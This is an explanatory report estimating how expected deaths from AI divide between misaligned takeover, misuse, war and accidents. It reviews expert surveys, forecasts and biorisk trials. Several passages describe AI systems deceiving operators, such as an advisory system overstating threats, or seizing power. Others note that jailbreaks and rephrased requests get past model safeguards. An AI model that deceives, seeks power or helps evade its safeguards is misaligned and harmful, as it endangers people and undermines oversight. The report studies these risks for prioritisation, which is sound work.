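# How many of the deaths expected from AI would come from misuse, war and accidents rather than misaligned takeover?

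## What counts as an AI-related death, and how are expected deaths calculated?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could kill people in several ways. Terrorists could use it to help make a biological weapon. Armies could let it decide whom to attack. A faulty system could crash a car or black out a city. AI systems could also one day take power from humans and kill some or all of them. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent these outcomes, often argue for funding by citing the number of lives at stake. In many versions of this argument, most of the deaths would come from a takeover. Those versions depend on what AI systems would do with people after taking power, which nobody knows. If a takeover killed few people, how many expected deaths from AI would remain, and would they still justify large spending on AI safety?

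The share of people a takeover would kill matters most to someone who counts only deaths among people alive today. Suppose a takeover has a 1% chance of happening in a world of 8 billion people. If it would kill half of them, that is 40 million expected deaths. If it would kill one person in a thousand, that is 80,000, and anyone arguing from deaths would have to rely more on those from terrorism, war and accidents. The number matters less to someone who minds the loss of human control in itself, or who cares mainly about the long-run future. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that whether the expected toll of a takeover is 25% or 90% of living people doesn't much change what one should do, because humans would lose power either way and the future would probably be much worse for it. The difference matters more to a government that puts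 a dollar value on each death it prevents, or to a donor who compares AI safety with malaria nets.

### Takeover, misuse, war and accident

Writers on AI risk often use the same terms to mean different things. In this report, a *misaligned takeover* means that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power from humans. The report also adopts two exclusions from Redwood Research. A takeover doesn't count as misaligned if some other human group controls the AIs, so if a general seizes a country with obedient AI, the resulting deaths count as misuse. It also doesn't count if the AIs gained their power by trading with humans and largely kept their side of the deals. *Loss of control* is a broader term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped write, uses it for scenarios where AI systems operate outside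 anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

*Misuse* means that a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) counts only harm that goes against the developer's intent, so an army that uses a targeting system as its maker intended is not misusing it. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* counts every existential catastrophe that results from human decisions as misuse, including wars and unintended escalation, and leaves "accident" for cases such as a takeover by misaligned AI. Two surveys using these different definitions could therefore both attribute a third of the risk to misuse but give very different estimates of the risk from war.

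To avoid that, this report counts war as a separate category, covering deaths that AI adds by making armed conflict more likely, larger or deadlier. *Escalation* is when a dispute or limited war grows into a larger conflict, whether or not anyone wanted it to. An *accident* is harm from AI that no one intended and that involves no attempt by the AI to seize power.

Many AI risks also stem from pressures on the people involved. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, pointed out that the usual division into accidents and misuse covers only the last link in the causal chain. They added *structure*, meaning the incentives and surroundings that push even competent, well-meaning people toward dangerous choices. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. On one contested account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast,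 all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization and so helped cause a war that few had wanted, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. In a structural case, changing one person's behavior would do little to reduce the danger.

Structural risk is a poor category for counting deaths, though. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone it had detected in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off, Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain, because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The death was an accident with a structural cause. Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk and concludes that it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.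 That seems right for a count of deaths. Structure helps explain why people die, but each death is counted under takeover, misuse, war or accident.

Even those four categories can overlap. A military advisory system whose training rewarded confident warnings might learn to overstate threats it has reason to doubt. In a crisis, officers might believe it and strike first. Shah and colleagues would call the system misaligned, since it knowingly causes harm that its developers did not want. The officers meant only to defend their country, and their military had put the system into service without proper testing because of rivalry with another power. The deaths would still count as war deaths, because humans fight the war and the AI never holds power. If the system had instead overstated the threat to gain power through the war, and succeeded, the same deaths would count as takeover deaths.

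Suppose a terrorist gets help with a weapon from a chatbot that should have refused. The terrorist misused the model, but its safeguards also failed, which looks like an accident from the developer's side. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. If the developer had cut its testing short to beat a rival, the deaths also have a structural cause. This report counts these deaths as misuse because somebody intended them. It counts each death only once, under takeover if a takeover succeeds, otherwise under the human purpose behind it, and under accidents only if there was no such purpose.

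Other people would define these categories differently. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveyed the competing schemes and found that sorting risks into categories is fairly subjective. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. A death counted in one category might also have been prevented by safety work aimed at another. Shah and colleagues recommend defending against each component of a mixed case, so work on misalignment might well have stopped the war above.

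If an AI kills a great many people in a failed attempt to seize power, those deaths don't fit well in either category. Redwood Research includes deaths from failed attempts in its takeover toll when they happen on the way to a successful takeover. If no attempt ever succeeds, there has been no takeover, and "accident" hardly fits either. The cleanest approach is to list these deaths separately and count them in neither total.

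### Expected deaths

The expected number of deaths is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the number of people it would kill, summed over all the outcomes:

E = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

Here is an invented year in which at most one of two disasters can happen.

| Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 98.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller disaster | 1% | 1 million | 10,000 |
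| Larger disaster | 0.01% | 1 billion | 100,000 |

The larger disaster is a hundredth as likely as the smaller one but kills a thousand times as many people, so it contributes ten times as many expected deaths. Together the two disasters account for 110,000 expected deaths, but the death toll is zero at both the median and the 98th percentile. A forecaster who says that AI will most likely kill nobody next year and one who expects 110,000 deaths may therefore assign the same probability to every outcome.

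The total also depends mostly on the chance of the larger disaster, which is the hardest number to estimate. Tripling the chance of the smaller disaster adds 20,000 expected deaths, while raising the chance of the larger one from 0.01% to 0.03%, a change few people could defend or refute, adds 200,000.

Disasters come in more than two sizes, of course. *Pandemic risk*, an economic study of influenza, follows insurance practice and starts from r(s), the annual probability of a pandemic more severe than s. Expected severity is then the area under that curve:

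E = ∫₀^∞ r(s) ds

This method gives the same answer for the invented year. The chance of exceeding a given toll is 1.01% for any toll below one million and 0.01% for tolls from one million up to one billion. Multiplying each chance by the width of its range gives areas of 10,100 and 99,900, which add up to 110,000 expected deaths.

Estimates for natural pandemics show how much of an expected death toll can come from rare, severe events. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated the next year 100,000 times and found an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics. Many of the simulated years had few such deaths or none. The Center for Global Development, the think tank that published the working paper, stresses that rare and severe epidemics account for most of the average. A separate forum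 analysis, *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, attributes 94% of epidemic deaths, measured as a share of world population, to events that kill at least 0.1% of everyone alive.

The same work shows how uncertain the estimates are for the worst pandemics. Madhav and colleagues report confidence intervals of roughly 5–20% around most of their probabilities, widening to 40% or more for the worst pandemics. Those intervals cover only random variation among simulations, not the chance that the model is wrong. They also warn that a short historical record tends to understate the probability of extreme outbreaks. When they extended a series that ended in 1995 to include outbreaks up to 2020, the average outbreak size increased. Mass deaths from AI have no comparable historical record, so their probabilities have to come from judgment, experiments and analogies.

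Surveys of forecasters usually report the median answer. If four forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and a fifth puts it at 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is just over 2%. Multiplying the median by a death toll in effect ignores the fifth forecaster. It isn't obvious whether to use the median or the mean, since the fifth forecaster may know something the others don't or may simply be careless.

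The period an estimate covers also matters. The Center for Global Development puts the annual chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills around 10 million people at 4.2%, which comes to 35% over a decade and 66% over 25 years. An annual probability p converts to 1 − (1 − p)^y over y years, assuming that the risk stays constant and each year is independent of the last. AI changes a good deal from one year to the next, so its risk almost certainly won't stay constant, and an annual estimate for 2028 is a poor guide to the risk in 2045.

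### Additional deaths, gross and net

AI will often be only one of several causes of a death. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how better data collection and processing might let a state find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines. The rival would then have reason to strike early in a crisis, for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. AI would have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI took part in the fighting. Whittlestone classifies this as a "non-AI" risk that AI partly causes. An estimate should attribute some, but not all, of the deaths in such a war to AI.

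The way out is to count *additional deaths*, those that occur with AI minus those that would have occurred without it:

A = p₁d₁ − p₀d₀

where p₁ and d₁ are the probability and the toll with AI, and p₀ and d₀ the same without it. Say that a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, and that AI raises its annual probability from 1% to 1.1%. (Both figures are made up.) The total is 1.1 million expected deaths a year, of which AI adds 100,000. If AI also made the war deadlier, so that it killed 110 million, the additional figure would be 210,000.

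For biological weapons, the formula can use published forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the risk from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the higher probability would mean 1,500 expected deaths a year, 1,200 more than the lower one. Both figures are minimums because, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the question was about epidemics above that size. However,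 some of the increase may come from other advances in biotechnology, which would probably also have happened in a world where models match top virologists.

The remaining choice is whether to subtract the lives that AI saves. COVID-19 shows how this choice can change a death count. Countries reported 5.42 million deaths from the disease in 2020 and 2021, while the World Health Organization estimated 14.8 million excess deaths, a figure that Madhav and colleagues discuss. Excess deaths include unreported COVID-19 deaths and deaths caused by overloaded health systems, minus the deaths that the pandemic averted, for instance because lockdowns cut traffic and influenza. In Australia, Japan and New Zealand, the pandemic averted more deaths than it caused, so excess mortality over those two years was negative even though the virus killed people there.

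A net figure for AI would have the same oddity. If AI medicine saved a million people and an AI-enabled weapon killed 100,000, the net toll would be negative, but preventing the weapon would still save 100,000 lives. Because the question is how much harm safety spending could prevent, this report counts gross additional deaths from here on and gives net figures where they are available. The gross count includes a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car even if self-driving cars are safer overall than human drivers, while the net figure compares deaths from the two. Indirect deaths also count, such as those of patients in a hospital that has lost power. The net figure becomes essential when a safety measure would also delay AI's benefits, because the deaths of people waiting for a treatment must then be weighed against the deaths the measure prevents.

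## How have researchers and forecasters divided the risk?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate that divides the expected deaths from AI by cause. Researchers and forecasters have estimated probabilities instead. Some assumed that AI had caused a disaster and estimated how likely each cause was. Others gave separate probabilities for disasters from AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Their definitions of a disaster ranged from an event with 50 deaths to human extinction. In their estimates, takeover tends to account for a larger share of the worst disasters than of the smaller ones.

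### Existential catastrophe

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) was an early attempt to divide the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organizations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and give the probability that each of five scenarios was responsible.

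Three of the scenarios involve misaligned AI. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and humans die out or lose all say over the future once those AIs are capable enough. In the third, which unfolds more slowly, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence. The other two scenarios are a war that becomes an existential catastrophe only because of AI, and deliberate misuse outside such a war.

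The median respondent gave the misaligned-AI scenarios a combined 50%. On average, war and misuse together got 26%, and about a quarter went to scenarios that weren't on the list. Respondents disagreed widely. For each scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. They also weren't very confident in their answers, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

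This division is hard to translate into deaths. AIs could pursue the wrong goals and leave humans with less influence without killing anyone. The definition of an AI catastrophe also covered a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently short of its potential. One reader pointed out that the definition also seemed to cover a nuclear war that a safe AI would have prevented. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have told respondents so. The answers also predate the release of ChatGPT by more than two years.

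*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models answered a standard survey question in November 2026. The models estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, then chose the most likely cause from a list of four. The median probability was 10%. Of the answers about cause, 88% were loss of control over AI, 10% were competitive pressure among companies and militaries, 1% were organizational failures, and almost none were malicious use.

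These percentages are shares of the models' answers, not of the risk. A model that put 40% on loss of control and 20% on each of the other causes would have given the same answer as one that put 100% on loss of control. Kauk also thinks the models are probably repeating what humans have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. So the 88% is weak evidence that takeover dominates the risk, though it is better evidence that writing about the risk focuses mainly on takeover.

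### The deaths of most people

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want), published personal guesses in April 2023 that come closer to dividing deaths. He put a 20% chance on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. Of those 20 percentage points, 11 came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. He later explained that "most" meant more than half, and that his probability was fairly close to the fraction of humanity he expected to die. If that is true of each part as well as the total, expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people would be about 880 million from takeover and 720 million from other causes, a split of 55 to 45.

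Christiano told readers to treat those numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. Only one of his guesses, a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, had much to do with his job. The 9% also covers anything that kills most people during the rapid change that follows powerful AI, including some deaths that might have happened without AI.

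One commenter doubted Christiano's 9%. The commenter put the chance of takeover at 24%, close to Christiano's 22%, but saw no particularly strong argument for any single misuse catastrophe and gave all of them together a 10% chance of being existentially bad. The commenter argued that the world is very robust and that derailing it would take active effort. Christiano replied that he also thought the world was reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover. The two had similar views on how often people would survive a takeover. The commenter expected many humans to live reasonably well in about half of takeovers, and Christiano's 11% for deaths from takeover is half of his 22% for takeover itself.

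The commenter's doubt matters less for a count of deaths than for a count of existential catastrophes. A war or pandemic could kill a billion people and still leave humanity with a good chance of recovering, so someone can think that misuse and war will almost never end civilization and still expect them to kill a great many people.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an entry in an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, tries to count both kinds of catastrophe. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any economically valuable mental task as well as a human professional. Its starting point is a pair of forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. In May 2023, Metaculus forecasters put a 38% chance on the human population falling by at least 10% during some five-year period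 before 2100. If a global catastrophe did occur, they gave a 46% chance that it would be due to AI. The essay multiplies these and then adjusts for the chance that AGI arrives:

P(AI catastrophe by 2100) = 38% × 46% ≈ 17%

P(AI catastrophe, given AGI by 2070) = 17% ÷ 65% ≈ 26%

The 65% comes from a separate model of AI progress and is a lower bound on the chance of AGI by 2070. Dividing by it assumes that AI catastrophes happen only if AGI arrives by then. If AGI arrived in 2080 and caused a catastrophe in 2090, that catastrophe would belong in the 17% but not in the 26%, so the 26% is probably a little too high. A higher chance of AGI by 2070 would also lower it, to 21% if the chance were 80%.

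The essay then splits the 26% by whether the catastrophe involved loss of control. A catastrophe could follow intense or mild competition, fast or slow AI progress, one AGI or several, and aligned or misaligned AGI, which makes 16 combinations, each with its own probability. For example, intense competition (60%), fast progress (50%), several AGIs (40%) and misalignment (80%) multiply to 9.6%. The chance that the catastrophe involved loss of control also varies by combination, from 70% in this example to only 1% after mild competition, slow progress and a single aligned AGI. After weighting these chances by the probability of each combination, the essay attributes 35% of catastrophes to loss of control and 65% to other causes.

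Finally, the essay estimates how often humanity could recover from these catastrophes. Its figures imply that about 63% of those involving loss of control are unrecoverable, compared with about 35% of the rest. The table below shows the resulting probabilities, given AGI by 2070. The essay rounds them, so the columns don't add up exactly.

| | Loss of control | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 5.7% | 6.0% |
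| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% |

On these numbers, loss of control and other causes are about equally likely to permanently ruin humanity's future, but the other causes are more than three times as likely to produce a catastrophe that humanity recovers from. Comparing only existential risk misses most of that difference. Every input is a single guess with no range, so the gap between 5.7% and 6.0% is meaningless, and according to the essay, a proper analysis of the uncertainty might overturn its conclusion.

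The essay also draws its categories differently from this report. It assigns every mixed case to loss of control, so if a power-seeking AI corrupts public debate and a nuclear war follows, the whole war counts as loss of control. The essay also includes wars that automated military systems escalate by mistake, which this report would count under war. Moving such cases would shrink the 35% assigned to loss of control. But the other 65% includes stable dictatorships and the permanent adoption of mediocre values, which need not kill anyone, even though the calculation began with a tenth of humanity dying.

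In the comments, one critic questioned whether a pandemic made with AI would differ from those health authorities already prepare for, if humans still controlled the AI. The critic also noted that the essay leaves out cyberattacks. One of the essay's writers disagreed about pandemics and called the risk of highly novel strains non-trivial, but was unsure how AI might create them. The writer agreed about cyberattacks and said the team could have done better by talking to at least a few researchers instead of relying so much on the literature.

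### Separate odds for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds. Superforecasters are generalists whose past forecasts had scored well for accuracy. Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the institute, and Williams wrote *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Both report median probabilities for the period up to 2100. In the table, a catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 alive.

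| Cause and group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogens, biorisk experts | 3% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill nearly everyone. The AI experts' estimates of the risk from AI were roughly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction, and months of argument didn't close the gap.

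One reason to lean toward the lower figures is that participants who scored best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to be less worried. Among AI experts, the top-scoring fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% instead of 12%. But that fifth was only five people, and Hadshar stresses that skill at predicting other forecasters may not carry over to predicting events decades away. Superforecasters have mostly proved themselves on short-run political and economic questions.

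The biological figures come from even fewer people. The organizers feared that discussing pandemics on this scale might spread dangerous ideas, so they kept these questions out of the main tournament and asked them in separate surveys without debate. Only seven biorisk experts completed the last survey. The organizers had recruited some of the experts through groups concerned with existential risk, so the experts were probably more worried than most people in their field. The estimates also fall quickly as the death toll rises. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, five times their figure for one that kills more than 10%.

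The tournament's rows don't separate takeover from war and misuse. When forecasters explained how AI might kill so many people, they mentioned nuclear weapons, biological weapons and attacks on supply chains. Williams suggests that the biorisk experts may have been thinking partly of pathogens that an AI releases on purpose. Some takeover deaths may therefore be in the pathogen rows, and some deaths from war or misuse may be in the AI rows. The nuclear row covers all nuclear war, whether or not AI contributes to it.

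These forecasts predate the current generation of AI, and participants knew that their answers depended on how soon advanced AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Hadshar also lists a Metaculus figure of 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, less than a quarter of the 17% that the contest essay derived from Metaculus questions. Starting from 3.99% would reduce every probability in the essay by the same factor, but its 35/65 split would not change.

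### The 2026 surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. If such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031.

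The causes forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. All of these are accidents, misuse or war. An AI doesn't need anything like control of the world to kill 50 people, so a survey about smaller disasters will make takeover look like a minor concern. A cyberattack that destroys $100 billion of property would also qualify, even if it hurts nobody.

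The panel also forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The answers depended on how fast AI progresses by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
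|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid-progress figures for 2050 and 2100 are close to the 5% and 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The optimists and the pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into preventing a larger one. If they are right, the smaller disasters would still kill people, and a forecast that covers only the largest disasters would not count those deaths.

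The institute did not divide these figures between takeover and other causes, but it did compare AI with everything else that might kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some experts gave AI a high share because they expected it to play a part in almost any catastrophe, while others regarded the main non-AI threats as large in their own right. The disagreement is partly about attribution, since the first group would tend to count a war entirely as AI risk even if AI only made it more likely.

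*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent list of risks. The lead researchers, from MIT and the University of Queensland, conducted a Delphi study, surveying 272 experts in three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025 and showing them one another's ratings and reasons after each round. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030.

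Under "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risk, experts on average gave a 21.0% chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, 21.5% from AI with dangerous capabilities, and about 17% from AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals. If governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, the first two averages fell to 12% and the third to 9%. With those precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from incapable or unreliable AI, the category closest to what this report calls accidents, between 5% and 10%.

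The estimates of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 17% for takeover don't show that the first would kill more people. The confidence interval around the 21.0% runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes 17%, and the categories overlap. Dangerous capabilities, for example, is defined to cover harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and ordinary failure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a case in which AI helps to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The weapons category also mixes war with misuse, since it includes both national programs for autonomous weapons and lone attackers with off-the-shelf tools. The percentages can't be shares of a single total either, because experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and those alone add up to at least 180%.

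The scale is an even bigger problem for anyone counting deaths. More than a million deaths count as catastrophic, but so do $100 billion in losses, the global collapse of democracy and a worldwide loss of privacy. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, experts had to rate each outcome by the highest level that any type of harm reached, so an attack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would get the same rating as an epidemic that killed 2 million. With precautions in place, experts gave environmental harm the same 12% chance of being catastrophic as weapons and cyberattacks, and gave inequality and unemployment 11%. They probably did not expect job losses to be nearly as likely as weapons to kill a million people by 2030.

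Experts also gave probabilities only for risks they claimed to know about; 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in AI that pursues its own goals. Specialists in a danger may well worry about it more than others do, so part of the gap between rows could reflect differences in who rated each risk.

The Delphi experts seem more worried than the forecasting panel. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21% chance of harm from weapons and cyberattacks alone by 2030, using the same threshold for financial damage but a far higher one for deaths. The broader list of harms may explain some of the difference. Saeri and colleagues also note that their experts are risk specialists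 without a forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned.

### Why probabilities are not shares of deaths

Even with separate categories and a threshold based only on deaths, each probability would still need a death toll. The superforecasters' figures from 2022 show how much this can matter. Suppose that every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of 8 billion people, the lowest toll that could count. The expected deaths by 2100 would then be:

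Nuclear war: (4% − 0.074%) × 0.8 billion + 0.074% × 8 billion ≈ 37 million

AI: (2.13% − 0.38%) × 0.8 billion + 0.38% × 8 billion ≈ 44 million

The same sum for engineered pathogens gives about 7 million. Nuclear war is almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, yet AI has the higher expected toll because more of its catastrophes end in extinction. The order isn't secure, though. If a nuclear war that leaves survivors kills 20% of people instead of 10%, its total rises to about 69 million and it overtakes AI again. Nobody asked the superforecasters which of these tolls they had in mind. (Combining medians from separate questions is also a rough method, since the median answers may come from different people.)

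Forecasters disagree about the death tolls as much as about the probabilities. The contest essay cites a third Metaculus forecast, a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, kills at least 95% of people. This implies that the average AI catastrophe kills at least 68% of humanity, while the superforecasters' medians imply at least 26%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is and still differ by a factor of more than two in the deaths they expect from it.

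The gap is much wider between small and large disasters. The panel's experts in 2026 thought an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was more likely than not by 2050. If every such event killed exactly 50 people, a 62% chance would mean 31 expected deaths. Even with slow AI progress, the same experts gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2050, which means at least 8 million expected deaths. Forecasters put cyberattacks and infrastructure errors at the top of their list of causes for the likelier event, but even if that list is entirely right, we can learn almost nothing from it about the causes of most expected deaths. We would need to know how much of the 1% comes from takeover, and how much from an engineered pandemic or a war that AI helped to start.

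In a better survey, forecasters would give the chance that each cause kills more than 1,000 people, more than a million and more than a billion by a fixed date, both with and without AI, and would count each mixed case under only one cause. The forecasts on language models and epidemics come closest to this for a single cause, since they compare the odds of a given death toll with and without certain AI capabilities. Redwood Research has estimated how many people would die in a takeover, but the surveys above did not include this question. Comparing takeover with the other causes therefore requires estimating each cause's death toll separately.

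## How many deaths should be expected from AI-enabled biological weapons?

Biological weapons are a good cause to start with because several groups of forecasters have estimated how much AI changes the risk. Researchers have focused on the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic, but the number of people it would kill is more uncertain and has a larger effect on the expected number of deaths.

### How AI could add deaths

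Very few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and few of those have the training to make a biological weapon. A language model could guide someone through laboratory work that would otherwise take years to learn, so more people could try.

AI could also make each attempt more likely to work. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the chemical nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a group that studies long-term resilience, explains that the cult never worked out where and how to release it. With better planning, the attack could have killed hundreds. Current models are good at some kinds of logistics and might have spotted the problem.

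Experts, meanwhile, could use AI to make pathogens worse than any nature has produced. This takes specialized biological software that most people find hard to use, but AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can now run some of it for them. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that an expert with such agents can test far more designs than before. Scientists have also used AI to produce new viruses, and Guerra's *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) argues that this is a reason to build several layers of defense before the technology matures.

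If AI led more novices to attempt biological attacks, they would mostly use diseases that already exist. Experts who use AI this way are much rarer, but one who succeeded could cause a far deadlier epidemic. Most of the evidence so far is about novices.

### The 2025 forecasts

The estimates of a 0.3% or 1.5% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths come from the largest survey on the subject, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They forecast the risk for 2028, first as a baseline and then for each of 13 capabilities that language models might have by early 2026. The median expert's forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test,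 which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Some of the other capabilities raised the forecast about as much, and the superforecasters' results were similar.

Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models had probably also met a second condition by then, which was strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

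The fact that a model passed the test in 2025 may mean that the test was a poor sign of danger, rather than that the risk is now 1.5% a year. Someone who expected a model to pass in 2032 was probably imagining the AI of 2032, which would be better at many other things as well. A later survey fits this reading. After August 2025, the institute asked another panel of 77 forecasters about human-caused outbreaks in 2028, and their median was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. The comparison is loose because the two panels had different mixes of experts and superforecasters.

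In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but at 0.4% if two kinds of safeguards were also in place. First, AI companies would have to keep their best models' weights (the files needed to run them) private and block *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. Second, governments would have to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds.

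That forecast assumes strong rules, and the current rules are incomplete. Transformer reported in early 2026 that US law didn't require anyone to screen DNA orders, although two senators had just introduced a bill to change that. Most specialized biological design software is also open source, so nobody can withdraw it.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tried to measure how much language models help novices with laboratory biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates and all with little or no laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks working alone on tasks that model how scientists rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading models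 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology questions switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI.

In the group with language models, 5.2% of participants (four people) completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the group without them. The trial therefore found no evidence that AI helped novices finish, but it doesn't rule out that possibility, because the confidence interval runs from a drop of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

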